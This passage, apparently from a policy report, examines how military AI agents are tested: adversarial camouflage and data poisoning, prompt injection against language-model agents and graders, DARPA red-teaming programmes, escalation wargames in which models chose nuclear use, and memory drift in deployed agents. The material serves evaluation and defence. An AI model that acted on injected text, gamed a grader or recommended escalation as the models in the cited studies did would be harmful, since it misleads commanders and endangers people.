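Cutting the link may also change which system is running. Large language models usually run in data centres, so a unit that loses its connection either loses the agent or falls back on a smaller model on local hardware. The larger model's test results are weak evidence of how the smaller one will perform. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to presume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. He also warns that the technology is advancing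 faster than testing practice. Several companies that sell technology for such conditions, including Leidos and Latent AI, supported his report. The Atlantic Council, the research institute that published it, says that donors had no control over its conclusions.

Greater autonomy is an obvious remedy for jamming, because an autonomous drone could keep tracking a target and finish its mission after losing contact with its operator. But the drone would then depend on its own recognition software without a human check, and Manson's reporting suggests that this software is a weak point. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. Maven's algorithms, adapted for drones with data from the Pacific, could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms to many types of drone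 caused part of the trouble.

### Deception and the worst case

The failure rates in the previous section apply only if test cases resemble a random sample of what the agent will meet, but an enemy can choose inputs that make it fail. Suppose a recogniser misreads one image in 1,000 in tests. If an enemy learns which pattern causes the error and can paint it on every vehicle, the recogniser may fail on every vehicle, even though the tests correctly measured how often it fails by accident.

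Camouflage is an old and cheap form of deception. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that because of it, automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front. This is a practitioner's estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, but he sells such drones and has no reason to understate their performance.

Other deceptions exploit features that affect a machine's classification but not a person's. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes a well-known laboratory case in which small alterations to a stop sign caused a program to read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would still have seen a stop sign. An enemy who can reach the training data can also corrupt the examples before the system learns from them. The National Academies warn that retraining on new operational data can reduce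 performance if an adversary has poisoned those data. Retraining is the standard remedy for natural changes in conditions, so a force that retrains quickly also needs to know where its new images came from.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software for defence, argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides "no evidence" of how it behaves with an adversary present. This is a little too strong. A system that fails under normal conditions is unlikely to do better under attack, so ordinary tests can at least rule out bad systems, but they cannot show that a good result will hold up under attack. The white paper recommends search-based testing, in which a program repeatedly varies a simulated scenario to find the settings that make the system fail. This imitates an enemy's choice of conditions better than random sampling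 does. However, the paper lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps, so the tools do not yet cover the conditions that matter most here.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Agents built on language models have a weakness that image recognisers lack, because the model receives its orders and its information as one sequence of text. That sequence can include the operator's request, the developer's rules, retrieved documents and messages from other agents. Developers label the parts and train the model to obey some and only read others. This training gives the model a strong tendency to do so, but nothing in the model's design enforces the distinction. A sentence in a retrieved document that reads like an order may therefore change what the agent does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

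Databases avoid a similar problem by keeping commands separate from data. Their commands follow a strict grammar, so a program can mark a customer's name as data and the database will never execute it. English has no strict grammar that would allow the same separation. Format checks can confirm that an incoming report has the right fields, length and file type, but a hostile sentence in the remarks field can pass all of them.

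Screening for suspicious wording is harder in a headquarters than in an office. Military messages are full of genuine requests and orders, so a filter that blocked everything phrased as an instruction would block much of the traffic. A second language model can judge the text in context, but it reads the same words and can make the same mistake. Digital signatures help establish who sent a message, but they do not help when the enemy controls the sender's account or when an honest sender forwards a captured document.

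Command and control exposes an agent to this risk more than most work does. Richard and colleagues point out that agents choose which sources to query, in a setting that includes manipulation by adversaries. Testers therefore cannot list in advance everything an agent will read. An enemy may not need to insert an instruction, because a false report of a ship's position can mislead even an agent that follows its orders perfectly. The defence against false reports is corroboration from an independent source.

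Evaluators usually measure the risk by planting hostile text where an agent will find it and counting how often the agent acts on it. The attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If a single attempt works 1 percent of the time, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This is pass@k applied to the attacker, and reporting only the single-attempt rate can make a vulnerable agent look safe. The success rate depends just as much on the choice of attacks. A defence that stops every example on a published list may fail against someone who has studied the defence, so a useful evaluation lets the attackers adapt.

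The strongest protection is to limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. An agent that can summarise intercepted documents but cannot send orders, delete files or change the shared map will do less damage if hostile text in a document diverts it. Such limits do not make attacks succeed less often, and they make the agent less useful. An attacker can also still manipulate the summary, which matters if an officer acts on it. No armed force appears to have published how often hostile text diverts its agents, with or without such limits.

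### DARPA's attempts to measure robustness

In 2019, DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and better tests of those defences. DARPA's *GARD* criticises earlier evaluations for using simplistic measures that might have little to do with security.

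The programme's main public product is a set of testing tools. Armory, a virtual testbed, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks and then alter the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). It uses a software library of attacks and defences called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Researchers can use the APRICOT dataset to study adversarial patches in physical scenes. These patches are printed patterns that cause a program to misidentify objects.

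GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses", according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA's own summary lists the tools but gives no figure for how far the defences reduced successful attacks. GARD gave other researchers useful tools for measuring robustness, but a commander can't infer from the programme how robust any fielded system is.

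Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses the gap between laboratory and battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most published attacks assume the attacker controls the data and can inspect the model, so they may work less well in real operations. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and concludes that the risks to fielded systems remain "largely unknown". The evidence therefore supports neither sceptics who cite the altered stop sign as proof that military AI will fail nor suppliers who dismiss it as a laboratory trick.

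SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones of types that US forces could field within one to three years. The work is planned to take 24 months. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on four exercises with ground vehicles, measuring baselines for attackers and defenders and then improving the attacks. It then repeats the process with drones. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says earlier work concentrated too much on the AI model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

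Two features of the design could make its results unusually informative. The red team will receive different amounts of information about the system under test, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. The vehicles also carry more than one kind of sensor, with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team must consider effects on several sensors.

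No results from SABER appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported DARPA's $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems for the programme in February 2026 (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). If the 24 months began around then, the programme will end in early 2028. Bastian said that SABER concentrates on older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems, and that industry was already red-teaming language models. The programme will therefore leave out much of what armed forces are now buying, and an agent that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets falls largely outside it.

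### Redundancy and narrower limits

Engineers reasonably reply that a single recogniser may be fragile, but a force does not have to rely on one. It can combine several sensors, keep a person involved in the decision and use the agent only where it works.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 percent of enemy vehicles and each wrongly flag 5 percent of other vehicles, and their errors are independent.

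| Rule for raising an alert | Enemy vehicles missed | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either sensor flags | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both sensors flag | 19% | 0.25% |

Each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Both calculations also assume that the sensors' errors are independent, and an enemy will try to make the sensors fail together. If 5 percent of the vehicles sit under a net that defeats both sensors, the two together miss about 5.3 percent under the "either" rule, five times the figure in the table. A third sensor that the same net defeats would hardly help.

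The public evidence that redundancy works in practice is encouraging but limited. Kraus recounts an American raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. People and machines evidently make some different mistakes, so a combined team can catch more than either alone. In the same period, though, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, so the screeners also had many false alerts to reject. Maven later added satellite photographs, partly because satellites are harder to jam or shoot down than drones. This helps protect the supply of images but doesn't solve the problems caused by snow or camouflage.

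Restricting AI to narrow uses has somewhat better support. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives where targets are not camouflaged, and his company leaves the final strike to an operator. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, US Air Force official Cropsey says that in a narrow use, operators still have a good sense of what the result should look like and can check the AI's work. This is plausible for tasks such as estimating fuel, but less so for spotting a rare vehicle in thousands of images.

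Some American planners would apply the same idea at sea. They argue, according to Manson, that once war has begun and civilian ships have had time to leave, everything inside a declared area counts as hostile. The algorithm then only has to detect that a vessel is present, which is much easier than telling a destroyer from a freighter. But this relies on the assumption that every vessel there is hostile. If a fishing boat with a broken radio stays behind, or the enemy sends merchant ships into the area, an algorithm that detects every vessel correctly will still select the wrong target.

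## Whether benchmarks and wargames measure military performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In a wargame, people or machines command opposing sides and respond to each other's moves. Either can produce the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. A score is valid for a given purpose only if it predicts how well the system does the real task. For example, a planning tool's high score on a military doctrine quiz is useful to a commander only if tools with higher scores also produce better plans.

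Testers can check whether a doctrine quiz predicts performance in realistic exercises by scoring several tools on the quiz, having staffs use the same tools in the exercises, and comparing the two rankings. Without such a check, they have to argue that the quiz resembles real operations. According to Richard and colleagues, test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the version tested, the conditions, the sample of cases and the measure match real operations. A doctrine quiz may test the right version of a model, but it has no time pressure, consists of questions instead of missions, and counts correct answers instead of workable plans.

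### How many benchmarks concern defence

Few public benchmarks try to test military tasks, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. CSIS counted 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, and found that about 2 percent of the total related to defence. Most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

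The share comes from what CSIS calls "a simple search" of arXiv, a public site where researchers post papers. CSIS does not give its search terms, and different terms could change the result considerably. A search for "military" would miss a benchmark on satellite images or delivery routes that an army could use, and would include papers that mention defence only in passing. It would also miss tests that armed forces run on classified data and never publish.

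Two percent is a small share, but if it holds for 2025, it amounts to about 164 studies, three times as many as the whole field produced in 2022.

CSIS concludes that the Pentagon lacks proper evaluation, and that without a collection of military benchmarks its language-model tools "will prove brittle". The lack of public tests doesn't support that prediction, because a tool could perform well without being publicly tested. It does mean that outsiders have little to check suppliers' claims against. CSIS also has an interest in this conclusion, since the article launches its own project to build defence benchmarks.

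CSIS's better argument is that standard benchmarks lack validity because they ask fixed questions with clean data, while commanders decide on uncertain information against an enemy who hides his intentions. Adding thousands more of these tests would not fix that. CSIS suggests testing models the way armies test junior staff officers, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity, which requires someone to judge the answers.

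### Judging a plan that has no single right answer

Suppose an attack has damaged an air base and 12 aircraft need somewhere else to land. One plan sends them all to the nearest base, where they can refuel and fly again soonest, but a single missile salvo could destroy them. Another spreads them over three bases, which is safer but requires three ground crews. A commander who expects a second attack would choose the three bases, and one who needs the aircraft back within two hours would choose the nearest. Since either plan can be right, a benchmark cannot grade them against an answer key.

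Software can check parts of a military plan, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel, whether the runways are long enough, and whether a weapon works in the forecast weather. These checks reject impossible plans, but two plans that pass them all may differ greatly in quality. Testers can also compare the plan with one written by an expert, but this penalises good ideas the expert did not have. Or they can run the plan in a simulator, where the outcome depends on how the simulated enemy behaves.

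For overall quality, testers usually need human judges, and judges disagree. Imagine two officers who each accept 70 of 100 plans and give the same verdict on 80 of them. That sounds like close agreement. But two people who accepted 70 percent of plans at random would agree on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The officers have covered only about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

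(80 − 58) / (100 − 58) ≈ 0.52.

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. Reporting only that 70 percent of the plans were viable would hide that the officers often disagreed about which ones. Judges who know which plans came from a machine may also favour or distrust them, so a careful tester hides the source of each plan and sets the criteria in advance.

Developers often use a second language model to grade plans, because people can't read thousands of them quickly. Researchers have found that such graders tend to give higher marks to longer answers, answers placed first in a comparison and answers in the grader's own style. Most of that work concerns ordinary chatbot answers, so the size of these effects on military plans is uncertain. The grader can also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the plan. If neither accounts for cloud cover, for example, the grader will approve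 a heat-seeking weapon that can't detect its target. Prompt injection is also a risk, because a sentence in the plan that claims senior approval or addresses the grader directly may raise the mark.

Testers can measure a grader's leniency by giving it plans with known flaws. Suppose it approves every good plan but catches only 60 percent of the bad ones. A planning tool that produces good plans 80 percent of the time would score 88 percent, because out of every 100 plans the grader would approve the 80 good ones and 8 of the 20 bad ones. Testers who know the grader's detection rate can correct the score if the planted flaws resemble the ones the tool makes.

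### What models recommend in a crisis

Some researchers work without an answer key by measuring what a model tends to recommend, not whether it is right. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote 400 scenarios, divided equally between escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each offers two or three possible responses. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept its neighbour's refusal to reopen the matter or rush troops into the disputed area. Swapping different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

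Seven models were tested, the commercial ones in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B were the most escalatory, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least escalatory. The advice also varied by country. When the only choices were force or no force, Qwen2, the small Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half of the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. The differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

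The options offered affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked escalatory when it had to choose between force and no force, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, it mostly chose that. Real planning staffs write their own options, so neither score shows what Gemini would have proposed to them.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no ground truth. Force may be the right response to an invasion, so an escalatory model is not necessarily a bad adviser. CSIS, where several of the researchers work, later described the benchmark as using "real-world international crisis scenarios". But Jensen and colleagues call the scenarios simplifications, and some of the country pairings are deliberately unrealistic, such as France and Germany in the border dispute. The benchmark is most useful for warning militaries choosing between models that two models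 can give different advice on the same facts, and that one model can advise two countries differently.

Three studies from 2024 are often cited as evidence that language models are dangerous advisers:

- Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that models other than GPT-4 rarely de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios. People in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. The researchers suggest that the models learned from a literature on international relations that mostly analyses how conflicts escalate, but they did not test this explanation.
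- Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.
- Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the recommended course of action, according to Jensen and colleagues.

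The last finding matters most for validity. If a synonym can change a model's advice, a score on one wording is weak evidence of performance on another, and staff officers word their requests differently. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the results should not be quoted as failure rates for current agents. The evidence is also mixed, since Jensen and colleagues mention other work in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation in a wargame. They kept most of their own scenarios private so that developers would not train on them, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

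Payne tested later models in a different game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

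Because a game against a copy counts twice, each model appeared 14 times. Payne reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Highest level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and posturing | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

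The levels are cumulative, so a model that went straight to threatening a strategic strike would apparently count as having passed the line for tactical use without firing anything. Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. The models deliberately chose all-out war once in 42 appearances. Claude never reached it in 14 games, but by the exact formula behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 19 percent.

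In Payne's wargames, GPT-5.2's caution in one type of crisis did not predict its behaviour in another. It lost all four of its open-ended games against rivals but won six of the eight with a time limit. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where all-out war is 1,000, rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in those with a deadline. A tester who used only open-ended games would have called it passive. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

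No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also be partly responsible. Every match ended with a winner, and a model playing a national leader in a contest may behave differently from one advising a staff. Because the tournament had no human players, its results can't separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the game. They also can't show whether newer models escalate more or less than those of 2024, because the earlier studies used different scenarios and scoring.

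### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments come closer to a staff's daily work. Six companies and a military software team build planning tools in about two weeks, and officers who direct air battles then try them in a simulated operation in Las Vegas.

| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
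| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend actions against a target | Seven times faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten options in about 8 seconds; people took 16 minutes for three | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce full courses of action | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent usable; people 48 percent |

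Estimates of how much faster the machines were in DASH 2 range from 16 to 400 times. Col. John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said that they made recommendations 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop. The times in the table imply a factor of 120 for a complete set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided by the number of options to get 400. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the results.

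Checking the solutions could take a long time. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. If 70 percent were valid, the figure reported for one supplier's tool, 90 of every 300 would be flawed, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours per problem. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a more useful measure would be how often the top three work, but the department didn't report this. It said that one change to the algorithm "would have raised" the 70 percent to more than 90, which is a projection rather than a test result.

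DASH 3 produced the most impressive results. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. Ohlund later qualified these results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same roughly 20 pages of briefing documents, but the developers of the winning tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use.

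Some of these conditions make the comparison more realistic. Officers in a war would also face unfamiliar problems under pressure and forget things they had just read, so a tool that stores every missile's range would have an advantage there too. The clean data make the comparison less realistic, because a headquarters under attack may have nobody free to prepare them.

Choosing the best tool after the test also overstates how well the machines perform. Suppose six tools all have a true success rate of 80 percent and judges assess 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores would average about 89 percent by luck alone. Luck of this size can't explain a gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it is reason to expect the top-scoring tool to do somewhat worse next time. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, which would show buyers how well a typical tool performs.

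The 97 percent figure is also weak evidence that developers have fixed the weather errors seen in DASH 2. Those errors included a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so in DASH 3 the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

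Breaking Defense writes that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither its article nor Henley's says who judged whether they were viable, what criteria the judges used, how many plans there were, or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. If "viable" meant consistent with the ranges and probabilities in the briefing documents, the experiment mainly tested memory and bookkeeping, which software should do very well. The result is much stronger if experienced commanders judged the plans without knowing their source and would have been willing to carry them out.

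Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was fit for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were 97 percent reliable and nobody caught any errors, about 67 percent of plans would complete all 13 steps without an error.

In May 2026 the Air Force chained three of the steps together in a follow-up called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who gave feedback to the developers sitting directly behind them. Such feedback helps improve the software, but it is a poor way to grade it because the operators help shape the product and get to know its developers. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier, though the extra week of practice may account for part of the gain.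 In July, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

The DASH results are good evidence that software can quickly produce many plausible options from well-prepared data. Testing whether those options help a staff make better decisions requires uplift studies, which compare the same task done with and without AI help.

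### Why a hallucination score does not transfer

Critics of military AI often cite general tests of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, use a benchmark called HalluLens to argue that the Pentagon deploys models faster than it can evaluate them. They report that frontier models hallucinated roughly 27 to 85 percent of the time on the benchmark's short factual questions, and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so those models are no longer at the frontier.

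Even current scores would not give a planning tool's error rate. Short factual questions test what a model remembers from training, whereas the tools in DASH 3 worked from a briefing package that people had checked, which is a well-established way to reduce made-up information. The score also depends on which questions are chosen, as any success rate does.

A benchmark also counts errors per question, while a commander cares about errors per plan. Suppose a plan contains 40 names, ranges and times, and the tool invents one such detail in 1,000. About 4 percent of plans would contain an invented detail. Some of these errors would be harmless, but one might send a tanker aircraft to the wrong place.

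A tool with a low hallucination score can still produce unsound plans. In the DASH 2 example, the infrared weapon, the target and the cloud could all be real, and the plan would still fail because the tool did not account for the cloud when it chose the weapon. The War Zone's headline called such errors hallucinations, but they do not meet a strict definition of the term. Ohlund's statement that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" in DASH 3 can therefore be true even though 3 percent of the best tool's plans were not viable.

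Tests that ask about things that do not exist can be adapted to military planning. A tester could include a fictitious squadron, or a missile the force does not own, in a request and count how often the tool builds a plan around it instead of questioning it. The tester could also check every name and number in the finished plan against the briefing package. These checks would measure fabrication in the planning task itself and give the rate per plan that a commander needs, but experts would still have to judge whether the plan was good.

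## Whether test results still hold for the fielded system

A test measures one version of an agent at one time, but military software can change soon afterwards. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert describe in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* how the US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. An agent can also change without an update, as its memory and connections grow. A commander who relies on earlier test results needs a reason to believe that they still apply to the current agent.

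### Why the argument is the weak part

Engineers put that reason in writing in an assurance case. They divide a broad claim, such as the one about the warship agent's map, into narrower claims that they can test. A narrower claim might be that the agent checks any doubtful radar contact against a second sensor. The evidence might be that it did so for 90 percent of 1,000 recorded contacts. The engineers then have to explain why those recordings resemble what the ships will meet, and why the agent on board will behave like the agent in the laboratory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also advises engineers to list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, and to answer each one.

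Further trials of an agent before it is fielded cannot settle whether it will behave the same way on board. Suppose testers are 80 percent sure that it will, and would give a claim about its reliability an even chance of being true if it did not. Even after flawless tests, their confidence in the claim cannot exceed 90 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), and another 10,000 clean trials would not raise that limit. To raise it, they would need evidence that the agent on board behaves like the one they tested, for example from showing it the same contacts again after a month at sea.

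Richard and colleagues argue that agents undermine this resemblance. They collected 240 testing practices and identified the assumptions each one relies on about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the practice's description stated or directly implied it. They compared the resulting eight assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the freedom to choose sources. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy in July and August 2026.

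The eight assumptions fall into four groups: testers can specify the system in advance, the system is stable, its parts indicate how the whole will behave, and people can supervise it. One assumption concerns supervision, and the study leaves remedies for supervision problems to research on human operators.

### Specifying the agent in advance

Nobody can test every case, so testers sort cases into classes that should produce the same behaviour and try a few from each. These classes are unreliable for an agent that composes its own actions. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent reassigns units as a battle develops. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack one hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments of a single unit, so a tester might put them in one class and treat a good result for the maintenance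 unit as evidence about the screening unit.

A careful tester would put screening units in their own class, but thinking of every such class beforehand is harder. Twenty units and ten tasks allow 10^20 assignments, and whether one of them is disastrous depends on the timing and on where the other units are. Testers already deal with large numbers of cases, since the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other conditions. They can sample from those combinations by varying known factors, but an agent's plans have no equally obvious list of factors to vary.

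Testers also assume they control the inputs. To measure the effect of jamming, they would normally give a system the same sensor reports with and without it. But the warship agent chooses which ships and aircraft to ask, so jamming also changes which reports it reads. Suppose its map is 95 percent accurate without jamming and 85 percent accurate with it. The loss may come from poorer data or from the agent's decision to stop asking the surveillance aircraft, and the two problems need different fixes. Testers can separate them by repeating the jammed runs with a fixed list of sources, but those runs don't test how the agent chooses its sources.

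A third assumption is that testers know everything the system will connect to. A networked system's certificate covers a specific list of databases, platforms and tools, but an agent can gain new connections after the test. In the study's coalition scenario, the certificate becomes outdated when an ally connects its own agent, which follows different rules of engagement, secrecy rules and lines of authority. The headquarters may gain a more consistent picture across the coalition but lose track of which nation is responsible for which part of it.

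### Repeating a test on an agent that changes

Testers can estimate a failure rate from repeated trials only if each trial is an independent run of the same process. Each step an agent takes affects later steps, so two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans, at different times, even if neither staff made a mistake. Testers learn little about the agent from judging one plan, so they also need to measure the range of plans it produces.

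Memory also complicates testing, because if an agent remembers the first trial, the second is not independent of it. Testers can make the trials independent by wiping the agent's memory between them, but the results then describe an agent with no past, and no headquarters will have such an agent after the first day of use.

Testers also score behaviour against a fixed objective, while an agent may change its priorities as events develop. In another scenario, an agent coordinating several levels of command reorders their priorities, and lower headquarters redirect their units to match. The agent may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its orders can look the same either way. To tell which happened, a tester needs a record of what the agent knew and which objective it was pursuing, as well as its orders.

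### The same software, a different agent

Under normal practice, test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, such as a new software release. The study's maritime scenario involves an undeclared change. The agent passes the shared map from watch to watch, along with its own inferences from earlier observations, without marking which entries are inferences.

Suppose that an agent with an empty memory requested data from an escort ship's radar on 90 percent of doubtful contacts during tests, and was then deployed at sea.

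- On day 3, heavy rain fills the escort's radar with false contacts. The agent stores a note that this radar is unreliable, which is a sensible conclusion that night.
- On day 4 the rain clears, but the note remains. The agent now asks the radar about only 20 percent of doubtful contacts.
- On day 10 the agent condenses its notes. The new version keeps the word "unreliable" and drops the rain.
- On day 20 a small boat approaches that only the escort's radar can detect. The agent does not ask. The officer who took over at midnight sees an empty patch of sea and has no sign that the agent has been neglecting a working radar for more than two weeks.

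The ship's software is identical to the certified version. The configuration records show no change, so nobody orders a new test, and the 90 percent figure stays on file.

The Department of Defense guidebook gives a similar example of a vehicle that retrains itself in service. After getting stuck on fallen branches, it learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may be a poor rule on other brown ground. The guidebook calls test results for such a system only a "snapshot". Frequent routine work can also make the system forget its training for rare emergencies. The guidebook treats self-retraining systems as not yet widespread, but the problem in the radar example arises from stored notes, without retraining, so it also affects agents whose underlying model never changes.

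Wiping the memory at every change of watch would return the agent to its tested state but destroy the continuity it was meant to provide. Deleting only the bad note is better, though other agents may already have copied it or drawn conclusions from it. Developers could avoid much of this trouble by labelling each entry with its source and time, and by giving inferences about the weather or the state of a sensor an expiry date. Richard and colleagues report that developers rarely record where entries come from.

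### When each part passes its test

Engineers usually test the parts of a system first so that later tests can focus on the connections between them. This works when a specification fixes what each part sends to the next. Agents often send each other free text written during the run, so testers have no fixed connection to examine.

In the study's planning scenario, separate agents work on supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and a coordinating agent combines their results. Each part may be valid on its own but assume a different start time from the others. Suppose each agent produces a valid part 95 percent of the time. Suppose there are also two plausible start times, and each agent independently assumes the right one 80 percent of the time. All three parts are valid in about 86 percent of cases, but all three share a start time in only 52 percent (0.8³ + 0.2³). If the two kinds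 of error are unrelated, about 45 percent of the combined plans are both valid and consistent. Testing each agent separately, and accepting whichever start time it assumed, would still give each one a 95 percent success rate.

Giving all three agents the start time in a fixed field would remove this mismatch, but others could remain, such as different assumptions about where friendly forces are. Officers on a human staff might notice these when they talk to each other, but here the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

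Some measurements from outside the military support the concern. In an experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the result shows that models that are safe alone can be unsafe together, but not how often a planning staff would encounter the problem. Richard and colleagues also cite work in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. If a headquarters adds an agent and gets a slightly better result, the improvement may therefore be due to chance.

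### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testing could support if the methods mature.

| Claim | How to gather evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can be trusted in one stated role and setting | Sample tests from a declared set of conditions | An enemy can create conditions outside the set |
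| Testers can recognise a bad process behind a good answer | Check the sequence of steps and tool calls | Expert review is slow, and automated judges make mistakes |
| Rules stop dangerous actions before they happen | Have a separate program check each action | Rules cover only what someone wrote down |
| Testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeat runs, then monitor behaviour in service | Slow decline can come to look normal |
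| Testers can trace a change to its cause | Study logs, replay runs and alter memories | Developers must record the necessary data in advance |
| Corrections reach every decision that depends on them in time | Track which entries derive from which | Harm may come before the correction |
| Testers can measure how the group departs from its parts | Vary the agents and their arrangement | There are too many arrangements to try |
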